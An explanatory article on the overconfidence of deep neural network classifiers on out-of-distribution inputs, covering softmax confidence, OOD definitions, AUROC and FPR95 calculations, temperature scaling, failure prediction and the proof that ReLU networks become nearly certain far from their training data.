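# Overconfidence of deep networks on out-of-distribution inputs

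## What does overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs mean?

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by the object in them, or customers' messages by what the customer wants. With each answer it usually produces a number between 0 and 1, which people read as its confidence. Overconfidence on out-of-distribution inputs is the tendency of these networks to give their answers high numbers even when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers shorten "out-of-distribution" to OOD, and call inputs from the same source as the training data in-distribution, or ID. If a system's confidence stays high on OOD inputs, it can't use that confidence to recognize when it should reject an input or ask for help. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the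 field, describes a food classifier that should reject a user's selfie, and a driving system that should hand control to the driver when something absent from its training appears on the road.

CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A network that has learned these classes outputs a probability for each one, and the ten probabilities must sum to one. If the network is given a photograph of an apple, it still has to divide all of the probability among the ten classes, even though none of them is correct. The output format allows it to give 10% to each class or to put 97% on "bird".

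### Logits and softmax

Before there are probabilities there are raw scores. The last layer of the network computes one number per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to zₖ of k classes into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the scores sum to one. These steps preserve the order of the scores, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, so the class with the highest logit also gets the highest probability.

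Suppose a network can only classify images as cat, dog or truck, and a photograph produces the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 64.71, gives probabilities of 84.4% for cat, 11.4% for dog and 4.2% for truck. The largest probability, here 84.4%, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the simplest measure of a classifier's confidence.

Subtracting 10 from every logit gives −6, −8 and −9 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each exponential shrinks by the same factor and the factor cancels. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. If uniformly low logits were a sign that a photograph matched none of the classes, the probabilities would not show it.

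The 84.4% is a conditional probability. It means that if the photograph shows a cat, a dog or a truck, it is a cat with probability 84.4%. It does not measure how likely the photograph is to show one of those three things. The underlying premise is that test data come from the same distribution as training data, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) shows that a network whose only classes are cat and dog can give odd results. A picture containing one of each gets 50% for both labels, though a network that scored the labels separately might have given each 90%. A picture of a cactus must be classified as a cat or a dog.

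A softmax output is closest to "none of these" when all classes get similar probabilities, but a blurred photograph of a familiar animal can also produce that output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes *label uncertainty*, which is about which of the listed classes is correct, from *OOD uncertainty*, which is about whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network trained on cats and dogs learns features that distinguish the two. If an airplane happens to have one of those features, the network can classify it with high confidence even though it looks like neither animal. Adding an output for "anything else" requires training the network on examples of it, and Li and colleagues found that this worked only when those examples closely resembled the OOD inputs the network later received.

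### Three complaints under one name

People call networks overconfident for at least three different failings, and a cure for one can leave the others untouched.

The oldest complaint is poor calibration on familiar data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) defines a classifier as well calibrated when its confidence matches the true probability that its answer is correct. If such a classifier labels 1,000 test photographs with 90% confidence each, about 900 of the labels should be right. If only 800 are right, the network is overconfident, even though every photograph came from the expected source and belonged to a listed class. A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data. With a constant of 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence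 in "cat" drops from 84.4% to 62.9%, but the answer doesn't change.

Temperature scaling does little to correct the network's overconfidence on the apple, because it divides the apple's logits by the same constant. In a two-class network, it cannot change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so it could make the probabilities on familiar data much better calibrated without making familiar and unfamiliar inputs any easier to tell apart by confidence.

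High confidence on inputs that belong to no listed class is a separate problem, and calibration is a poor standard for it. Every answer about an apple is wrong, so a calibrated confidence would be zero, but a softmax over ten classes always gives its top class at least 10%. It is more useful to require that confidence be lower on apples than on ID photographs, so that a threshold can separate them. Researchers call setting such a threshold, on confidence or some other score, OOD detection.

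A network can also be confidently wrong on inputs whose correct label is one of its known classes. For example, when a hospital buys a new scanner, the images look different but the diseases are the same. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks with shifts of this kind, including new scanners, laboratory stains and locations, and found that improving calibration under the shift often worsened it on ID data. Several years earlier, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) reported in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that the traditional practice of correcting calibration after training fell short once the data shifted.

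A network may well be right on unfamiliar inputs, so refusing to answer is a doubtful remedy. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) trained a classifier to recognise positive and negative film reviews, then tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. Accuracy was 94.4% on the Yelp reviews and 93.8% on the film reviews. The classifier's confidence was therefore deserved, although it hardly distinguished the two sources, which can look like a failure of detection. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, switching to texts from other genres cut accuracy from 90.1% to 77.9%. A change of source does not by itself show whether the answers have become worse.

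### What counts as out-of-distribution

The apple is an example of *semantic shift*, a change in what the input is about. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, defines semantic shift as the training and test data having no labels in common. Arora and colleagues give a text example in which a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

The new scanner is a case of *covariate shift*, in which the input's appearance or style changes but its correct label is still one of the training classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A similar shift occurs in text when a model trained on film reviews is given book reviews, where "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise but "book" replaces "movie". Arora and colleagues call this background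 shift.

Researchers further divide inputs with a semantic shift into *near-OOD* inputs, which resemble the training classes, and *far-OOD* inputs, which resemble them less. For a CIFAR-10 network, a pickup truck is near-OOD and a photograph of a house number is far-OOD. CIFAR-10 has classes for automobiles and trucks but none for pickup trucks, which do have a class in the related dataset CIFAR-100, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) note in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) give examples for text in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* For a system trained to recognize requests for bank transfers, they count a question about the account balance as near-OOD because it belongs to the same domain but a different class. Their far-OOD example pairs film reviews, classified by sentiment, with factual questions such as who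 was the first American in space.

The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs is partly subjective and sometimes circular. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection in images, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) sorted the test sets for CIFAR-10 by content. They found this impractical for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so they grouped its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD inputs on ImageNet are therefore harder to detect partly by definition. *COOkeD* (2025) instead defines near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift, and far-OOD data as also having a large covariate shift.

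There is also no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution" (OOD). The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies the term whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and test, so the night-time street scene qualifies. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reserve it for samples outside the training categories, which makes the street scene in-distribution. Yang and colleagues also favour the narrow sense for most tasks, but they allow a second sense that covers inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". In that sense, a medical classifier designed to be cautious might rightly reject an image from an unfamiliar scanner, whatever disease it shows.

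Zhang and colleagues remarked that even the founding papers lacked a formal definition, and proposed one. Let D_ID be the reference distribution over pairs of input and label. Another distribution, D_OOD, is out-of-distribution with respect to it if for every δ between 0 and 1 there is a region of such pairs that

- holds more than δ of the probability of D_OOD, and
- holds less than ε of the probability of D_ID, for every positive ε, however small.

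When δ is 0.99, the definition requires a region that contains over 99% of the OOD cases and effectively none of the ID ones. Labelled pictures of cars meet this definition when the ID data are labelled pictures of animals.

The formal definition of OOD is stricter than it may look. Li and colleagues use a standard bell curve and the same curve moved two units to the right as a toy example of ID and OOD data. The curves overlap everywhere, so no region holds much of one and none of the other, and neither is OOD with respect to the other under the definition. The definition also counts as OOD some images that the benchmark it serves counts as ID. If a training set has only photographs of dogs, pencil sketches of dogs meet the definition, but Zhang and colleagues class such covariate-shifted images as ID because the label is still "dog". The definition applies only to distributions, so it can't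 determine whether a single picture is OOD. Even a very strange photograph may be a rare draw from the training distribution.

### AUROC and FPR95

To measure a detector, researchers give it a mixture of ID and OOD inputs and see how well its score separates them. Suppose the score is the MSP, and twenty ID photographs and five OOD photographs receive these invented values:

| Source | Confidence |
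|---|---|
| ID (20) | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.45 |
| OOD (5) | 0.89, 0.72, 0.62, 0.50, 0.40 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen OOD input as more unusual than a randomly chosen ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The 20 ID and 5 OOD photographs form 100 pairs, and a pair is correctly ordered when the ID photograph has the higher score. Ten ID photographs score above the OOD photograph at 0.89, 16 score above the one at 0.72, and 18, 19 and 20 score above those at 0.62, 0.50 and 0.40. That makes 83 correctly ordered pairs out of 100, an AUROC of 83%.

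FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, is measured at a single threshold, the one at which the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted at that threshold. Here 95% means 19 of the 20 ID inputs, so the threshold is 0.60. Three of the five OOD photographs score above it, so FPR95 is 60%. A detector can therefore have a fairly good AUROC and still accept most OOD inputs at this threshold.

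Neither figure depends on how common OOD inputs are, though in use this strongly affects the share of alarms that are correct. If one input in a thousand is OOD, this detector would raise 40 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones per 100,000 inputs.

FPR95 is also ambiguous, because papers disagree about which class is "positive". Li and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) use ID as the positive class, as in the calculation above. Hendrycks and colleagues use OOD, as do Zhang and colleagues. The threshold must then catch 95% of the OOD inputs, and the false positives are ID inputs flagged as OOD. With only five OOD photographs, reaching 95% means catching them all, so the detector has to flag everything at or below 0.89. That includes ten of the twenty ID photographs, so FPR95 becomes 50% instead of 60% on the same data, while AUROC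 stays at 83%.

*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that researchers switch between the two versions without saying so, even in papers that cite one another. The term "false alarm rate" is used inconsistently in work on text, too. Arora and colleagues count ID texts wrongly flagged as OOD, while Liu and colleagues use almost the same abbreviation for OOD texts wrongly accepted as ID. Readers need to check which inputs each paper counted before comparing the percentages.

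## How well does softmax confidence separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs?

The simplest out-of-distribution (OOD) detector uses only the classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a standard for later methods to beat. It requires no OOD examples and no change to the network.

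To set up the detector, an engineer runs the classifier on ID inputs that it did not see in training, records the MSP of each, and picks a threshold that most of them exceed. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) follows the common convention of accepting 95% of ID inputs. With 1,000 held-out photographs, that puts the threshold just above the 50th-lowest score. The system then flags every new input whose MSP falls below the threshold.

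This keeps false alarms at about 5% as long as inputs come from the familiar source. It does not limit the share of OOD inputs that pass, which depends on their scores. The engineer can measure that share only by testing with OOD inputs.

### The 2016 experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the detector on images, text and speech, using networks that are small by today's standards. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained a network with three fully connected layers of 256 units. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used a 40-layer residual network, a standard design for images. The text models ranged from a linear classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative to a recurrent network that tagged each word of Wall Street Journal text with its part of speech. Another recurrent network recognised speech sounds. Each network then received inputs from other sources:

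| Training data | OOD inputs | Mean confidence on OOD inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST digits | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST digits | Black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs | 87% | 95% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST digits | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
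| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| Amateur film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
| Amateur film reviews | Snippets by professional film critics | 63% | 94% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 held-out topics | 65% | 75% |
| 6 Reuters news topics | 2 held-out topics | 72% | 92% |
| 40 Reuters news topics | 12 held-out topics | 47% | 95% |
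| Newswire text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
| English speech | The same speech with background noise (8 kinds) | 52–60% | 98–100% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

On images, the AUROC never fell below 85%. The two weakest results, for held-out newsgroup topics and weblogs, came from text that resembled the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that weblogs are closer in style to newswire than tweets are. The tagger's confidence on weblogs may also have been partly justified, because most words in a weblog are ordinary nouns, verbs and other parts of speech included in its tag set.

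The image results may slightly overstate how well MSP separates ID from OOD inputs. The paper counts only correctly classified ID inputs in one passage and the whole ID test set in another. Excluding misclassified inputs removes many of the least confident ID inputs, which makes the rest easier to tell from OOD inputs. MSP has also performed worse on later benchmarks whose OOD classes are more closely related to the ID classes.

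### Confidence as a value and as a ranking

The MNIST classifier gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, so its confidence on such inputs can't be read as the chance of a correct answer. The AUROC for separating noise from real digits was still 90%, because the classifier usually gave real digits even higher confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high values to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities and so rarely spreads probability evenly over the classes.

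Softmax confidence can be far too high on OOD inputs and still rank them below ID inputs. Detection depends on the gap between OOD and ID scores, so the average confidence on OOD inputs is a poor guide to how well a detector will work. The digit classifier gave uniform noise an average confidence of 83%, yet the noise was almost perfectly separable from digits. Held-out newsgroup topics averaged only 65% but were much harder to detect, because a newsgroup classifier is often unsure about familiar posts too.

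A threshold turns the ranking into decisions. The following scores are invented, but they give noise an average confidence of about 91% and the detector an AUROC of about 90%, if digits and noise are evenly mixed within each band:

| Confidence | Digits (1,000) | Noise images (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.999 | 800 | 70 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 50 | 290 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 30 | 190 |
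| Below 0.90 | 20 | 250 |

A confidence threshold of 0.9 accepts three quarters of the noise images. A threshold of 0.95 accepts 95% of the digits but also 560 of the 1,000 noise images, so FPR95 is 56%. At 0.99, the detector catches 730 noise images but wrongly flags 100 digits. At 0.999, it catches 930 but wrongly flags one digit in five.

The more the two columns overlap, the more digits a threshold must reject to exclude the noise. The 70 noise images in the top band have the same scores as 800 digits, so raising the threshold further removes both in proportion. Only a score that orders the inputs differently could do better. Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't help. Squaring every confidence, for example, would lower the average on noise, but a threshold of 0.998 would then accept the same inputs as 0.999 did before.

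Rounding can damage the ranking when confidence values are very high. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that computers often round a top probability very close to 1 to exactly 1, so that many inputs tie for first place. They used MSP to separate right from wrong answers by a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, on CIFAR-10. For the same network, the AUROC was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 69.3% with 16-bit numbers. They recommend storing logits at 64-bit precision or dividing them by a constant before applying softmax.

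### What temperature scaling changes

Dividing the logits by a constant is temperature scaling, the repair for poor calibration. With temperature T, the confidence becomes

max exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T)).

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the classes, and a temperature below 1 concentrates it on the top class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularised temperature scaling for neural networks. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a statistical test that David Cox published in 1958.

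Guo and colleagues suggest a reason why networks become overconfident. Training rewards a network for giving the correct class a high probability, so even after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. In one of their runs on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the network's probabilities on test data got worse.

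To choose the temperature, an engineer finds the T that minimises the average loss on labelled ID data that the network has not trained on. The loss on each example is −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. Mattei and Loureiro show that, at the best temperature, the average loss equals the value expected if the network's probabilities were correct. An overconfident network has a higher loss than its probabilities imply, and raising the temperature closes the gap. Because T is the only number fitted, there is little danger of overfitting.

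Suppose a two-class network gives 99% confidence to every answer on ID data but is right only 90% of the time. A confidence of 99% corresponds to a difference of 4.60 between the two logits, and 90% corresponds to 2.20. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4.60/2.20, or about 2.09, therefore lowers every confidence from 99% to 90%. In real networks the confidences vary and the fit is not exact, but it can be very good. Guo and colleagues sorted predictions into 15 bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bands, weighting each band by its number of predictions. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced this average gap from 16.5% to 1.3%.

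Temperature scaling depends on the held-out data resembling future inputs, as Guo and colleagues state. The same temperature would lower a 97% confidence on an OOD image to 84%, even though neither class is correct. No fixed temperature can remove the near-certainty that some networks reach on inputs far from their training data.

Scaling still cannot reorder inputs when there are only two classes, because the MSP is then

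1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T)),

where z₁ is the larger logit, and this rises with the difference z₁ − z₂ whatever the temperature. In the example, a threshold of 98% before scaling accepts exactly the same inputs as a threshold of about 87% afterwards.

With three or more classes the order can change, because the temperature also affects how much the lower-ranked classes count. Let one input have logits 4, 2 and 2, and another 4, 3 and −4:

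| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 2 | 78.7% | 57.6% |
| 4, 3, −4 | 73.1% | 61.5% |

Besides its top class, the first input has two classes with moderate logits, and the second has one class with a high logit. Raising the temperature gives the moderate logits more weight, so the first input's softmax confidence falls below the second's.

The effect of temperature scaling on how maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranks inputs varies from network to network. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, write that scaling leaves the MSP ranking unchanged, which is strictly true only for two classes. It was nearly true in their tests on four image datasets, where the average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 87.6% with and without scaling. The AUROC changed on only one dataset,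 from 95.0% to 95.1%.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, found much larger effects in some of the 84 ImageNet classifiers they examined. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 77.3% with plain MSP. The temperature that best calibrated the network raised it to 81.1%, and a temperature chosen to improve the ranking raised it to 86.1%. For VGG16, an older network, the AUROC stayed at about 86.6% whichever temperature they used. Some adjustment of the logits could noticeably improve the ranking in 58 of the 84 networks.

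Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to explain the poor rankings, but networks with very high confidences tended to rank better. The networks that ranked poorly were often underconfident and spread too much probability over hundreds of unlikely classes. A low temperature suppresses those classes until the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the top two logits. The best temperatures for ranking were generally below 1, whereas correcting overconfidence requires one above 1, so a temperature that improves calibration can worsen the ranking, and vice versa.

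### Detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel also used MSP to detect a network's mistakes on ID data. The AUROC was 97% for MNIST, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100. On text it ranged from 82% for film reviews to 96% for tagging newswire. The confidence values themselves were again misleading, since the MNIST classifier's wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%. The 97% AUROC also has to be interpreted carefully, because the network misclassified only 1.7% of the digits and AUROC does not reflect how rare errors are. The area under the precision-recall curve, which does, was only 48%.

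*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines *failure prediction*, the usual name for this task, as rejecting misclassified ID inputs. It can require the opposite decision from OOD detection. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. If it correctly labels an ape of a breed missing from its training data, a failure predictor should accept the answer, though an OOD detector may be expected to flag the picture. A failure predictor should also flag a familiar bear that the classifier mistakes for an ape, but doing so would count as a false alarm in a test of OOD detection.

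Hendrycks and Gimpel tested softmax confidence on a network trained to recognise the sound in each short frame of a speech recording. Adding background noise hardly changed the network's error rate, which was 29.7% on clean speech and averaged 30.4% on the distorted recordings. In some cases the noise hardly changed its confidence either, and maximum softmax probability (MSP) detected restaurant noise with an AUROC of only 68%. This matters little for finding errors, because the answers were about as reliable as before, but it makes MSP a poor detector of OOD inputs. The researchers then added a component that reconstructed the input, and trained a scorer to tell clean recordings from ones with artificial noise. This "abnormality module" detected restaurant noise with an AUROC of 95% and raised the average AUROC across all the speech tests from 80% to 97%.

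Many later methods detect some kinds of OOD input better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) does, but they have been less successful at detecting misclassifications. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research traditions on photographs, wildlife-camera images and tissue slides, under changes ranging from blur to new classes. None of the published methods they tested beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. Methods designed for OOD detection did best when the new classes were far from the training classes, but their advantage mostly disappeared when the classes were closer.

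One of those methods was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes. Jaeger and colleagues trained a vision transformer to recognise broad groups from CIFAR-100, such as fish or trees, and tested it on unseen kinds within those groups. Averaged over all thresholds, 7.0% of the answers accepted by MSP were wrong, against 15.8% of those accepted by the distance score. When the network was trained on house numbers and given CIFAR-10 photographs as OOD inputs, the distance score did slightly better, at 4.9% against 5.3%. A benchmark on medical images, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), likewise found no advanced score that consistently beat MSP at detecting errors on ID data.

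Two comparisons from 2026 point the same way:

- Kalita and Singh tested image networks on data without artificial distortion. MSP separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 87.6%. The largest logit, used as a score by itself, reached 80.4%. The energy score, which sums the exponentials of all the logits and takes the logarithm, reached 78.4%.
- Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested ImageNet classifiers on corrupted images, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs. On a vision transformer MSP averaged 85.4% and beat all 18 of the other existing scores. Energy reached 77.4%. The Mahalanobis distance reached 42.3%, which is worse than chance, although on another network it managed 80.7%.

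Part of the explanation is that softmax keeps the differences between logits but discards their overall level. A picture that could equally well be a cat or a dog might produce logits of 10, 10 and 0 for cat, dog and truck. Its MSP is 50%, a good warning that the prediction may be wrong, even though the largest logit of 10 looks like strong evidence. A clearer picture with logits of 5, 0 and 0 has an MSP of 98.7% but a largest logit of only 5. The differences matter most for detecting errors between known classes, but the overall level may help to reveal that an input belongs to none of them.

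The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes detectors based on modified softmax scores as promising for novel inputs, but finds that they appear to perform worse at detecting actual errors. Its examples include the energy score and ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with small changes to the input. The 2026 results also help explain this finding, since they suggest that some of these modifications lose part of what plain MSP does well.

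MSP still misses the errors that come with high confidence. In each run of 1,000 images by Kalita and Singh, about 600 answers had a confidence of at least 90%, and about 15 of those were wrong. Attacks that make tiny changes to pixels to mislead the networks can even reverse the ranking. In the same study, MSP separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 37%, so the attacked images tended to have the higher confidence. A score that checked whether the answer stayed the same after slight rotation, blurring and similar changes reached 83%. On clean data, however, that score was worse than MSP at finding errors, and it took at least eight times as long to compute.

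Shin and Kim tried to recover information that MSP discards. MSP reduces the 768 internal features of their vision transformer to one number. Near any image, the features can change slightly in 767 of 768 independent directions with almost no effect on MSP. Their detector, CANARY, removes the main directions of variation from the features, compares what remains with correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines the result with MSP. The gain was small on the vision transformer, where MSP was already good (from 85.4% to 85.5%), and somewhat larger on a weaker network (from 83.2% to 84.1%). CANARY cannot detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class, because the image looks familiar on both MSP and the feature comparison.

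## Why can a ReLU network be nearly certain far from its training data?

Many image networks rely on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a ReLU classifier becomes almost certain of some class when its input moves far enough in almost any direction. The proof needs only a little geometry and the softmax formula, and it shows why no softmax temperature can fix the problem. The result explains less about overconfidence on photographs and many other real inputs, because they can't move arbitrarily far.

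### A network made of flat pieces

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant and applies the ReLU. For a given input the unit is either on, passing its sum along, or off, giving zero. As long as no unit switches, the network is a chain of weighted sums, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. The logits then have the form

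f(x) = Vx + a,

where the matrix V has one row of weights per class and a has one constant per class. Mathematicians call a function of this form affine.

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 3), and outputs their sum. The output is 0 when x is below 0, x when x is between 0 and 3, and 2x − 3 when x is above 3. The output therefore follows a straight line in each of these three regions.

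With thousands of inputs, the regions are polytopes, blocks with flat sides. There are finitely many of them, because N hidden units have at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns. Each region is also convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Hein and colleagues note that the same is true of networks with convolutions, skip connections, average or max pooling, and "leaky" ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

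### The proof

Multiplying an input x by a growing number t gives points tx on a ray that starts at the origin and passes through x. For an image, t = 2 doubles every pixel value.

The ray must end up in one region and stay there. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the ray cannot leave it and later return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray can change regions only finitely many times.

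Beyond that boundary V and a no longer change. If vₖ is the row of V for class k, the logit of class k is t·sₖ + aₖ, where the slope sₖ is the product vₖ·x. Let class 1 have the largest slope. Its lead over class k is

t(s₁ − sₖ) + (a₁ − aₖ),

and because s₁ − sₖ is positive, the lead grows linearly with t, whatever the constants are.

The softmax probability of class 1 depends only on these leads:

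p₁ = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes).

As all the leads grow, the exponentials shrink to zero and p₁ tends to 1, so p₁ exceeds any confidence level below 1 once t is large enough.

The argument fails if two classes share the largest slope. If two rows of V were identical, their classes could tie in every direction within a region, so the theorem requires that no region's V has identical rows. Distinct rows can still tie, but only for a set of inputs with zero volume, which is why the result holds for "almost any" x. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine identical rows in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway, and if a region did have them, the result could fail only in that region.

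The theorem does not specify which class the network will predict or how far out it becomes nearly certain. Before that point, confidence can rise and fall several times as the ray passes from region to region.

### An example with one input

Let a two-class network have one hidden unit, ReLU(x), and let its logits be one and two times that unit's value. For positive x the logits are x and 2x, so the top probability is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Dividing the logits by a temperature T changes this to 1/(1 + exp(−x/T)):

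| x | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 | Confidence at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 92.4% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 73.1% |
| 100 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 99.995% |

With T = 10, the network still reaches every level of confidence, but ten times further out. Fitting the temperature perfectly to familiar data only moves the point at which near-certainty begins.

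For negative x, the hidden unit outputs 0, so both logits are 0 and confidence stays at 50% however negative x becomes. The theorem's condition excludes this case because both rows of V are zero there.

Adding an ordinary extra output for "none of these" doesn't remove the problem either. It adds one more row to V, and that row may have the largest slope in only some directions.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the result to inputs in which only one feature becomes extreme, such as one measurement in a patient's record. If that feature affects every class's score differently in the final region, confidence again tends to 100%. The paper also covers methods that average several networks, or several versions of one network with randomly chosen units switched off. Far from the training data, the usual measures of uncertainty, including the spread of the averaged predictions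 and the disagreement between networks, settle at fixed values instead of continuing to rise. Those values can indicate high or low uncertainty. If half the networks become certain of one class and half of another, the average confidence is 50%, which a threshold could catch, but if they all choose the same class, it is close to 100%.

### How far is far?

Hein and colleagues measured how far an input must be scaled before an image network becomes nearly certain. They tested four networks, and the training sets included SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They filled images with random pixel values between 0 and 1, multiplied each image by a growing factor, and recorded the smallest factor at which the network gave some class 99.9% confidence. They also clipped scaled images by setting any pixel value above 1 to 1, the maximum valid value, and counted how many received more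 than 95% confidence.

| Training data | Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

For the digit network, "far" meant making the noise 1.5 times as bright. Retraining on noise with the CEDA and ACET methods did not eliminate the effect, although ACET raised the median scaling factor on three of the four datasets.

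The network's certainty about the clipped images is the more worrying result, since a camera file could contain such images. The theorem doesn't predict this result, because clipping stops the ray at the edge of the valid range. If pixel values are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, multiplying them by 8.1 pushes about 88% of them above 1, so clipping leaves most of the image at full brightness. The network's certainty about these saturated images may not carry over to other kinds of noise.

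The same study reports average confidence on images that were not scaled out of range. Here the noise was a mixture of shuffled training images and random pixels, blurred and then stretched to full contrast. For the last column, a 200-step search started from noise and changed each pixel by at most 0.3, on a 0-to-1 scale, to raise the network's confidence.

| Training data | Own test images | Images from other datasets | Noise | Noise optimised to raise confidence |
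|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 49.2–82.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.2–73.2% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 73.8–80.0% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 53.1–59.2% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 94.9% on its own test photographs, 80.0% on house numbers and 82.5% on noise. The last two figures are much too high for images that belong to none of its classes, but confidence still separated noise from the test photographs with an AUROC of 82.7%. On the optimised noise, the AUROC fell to 3.5%. The network was nearly always more confident on those images than on real photographs, though to a person they still look like noise. High confidence within the valid range therefore occurs near ordinary noise, where a search can find it, as well as in saturated images like the clipped ones.

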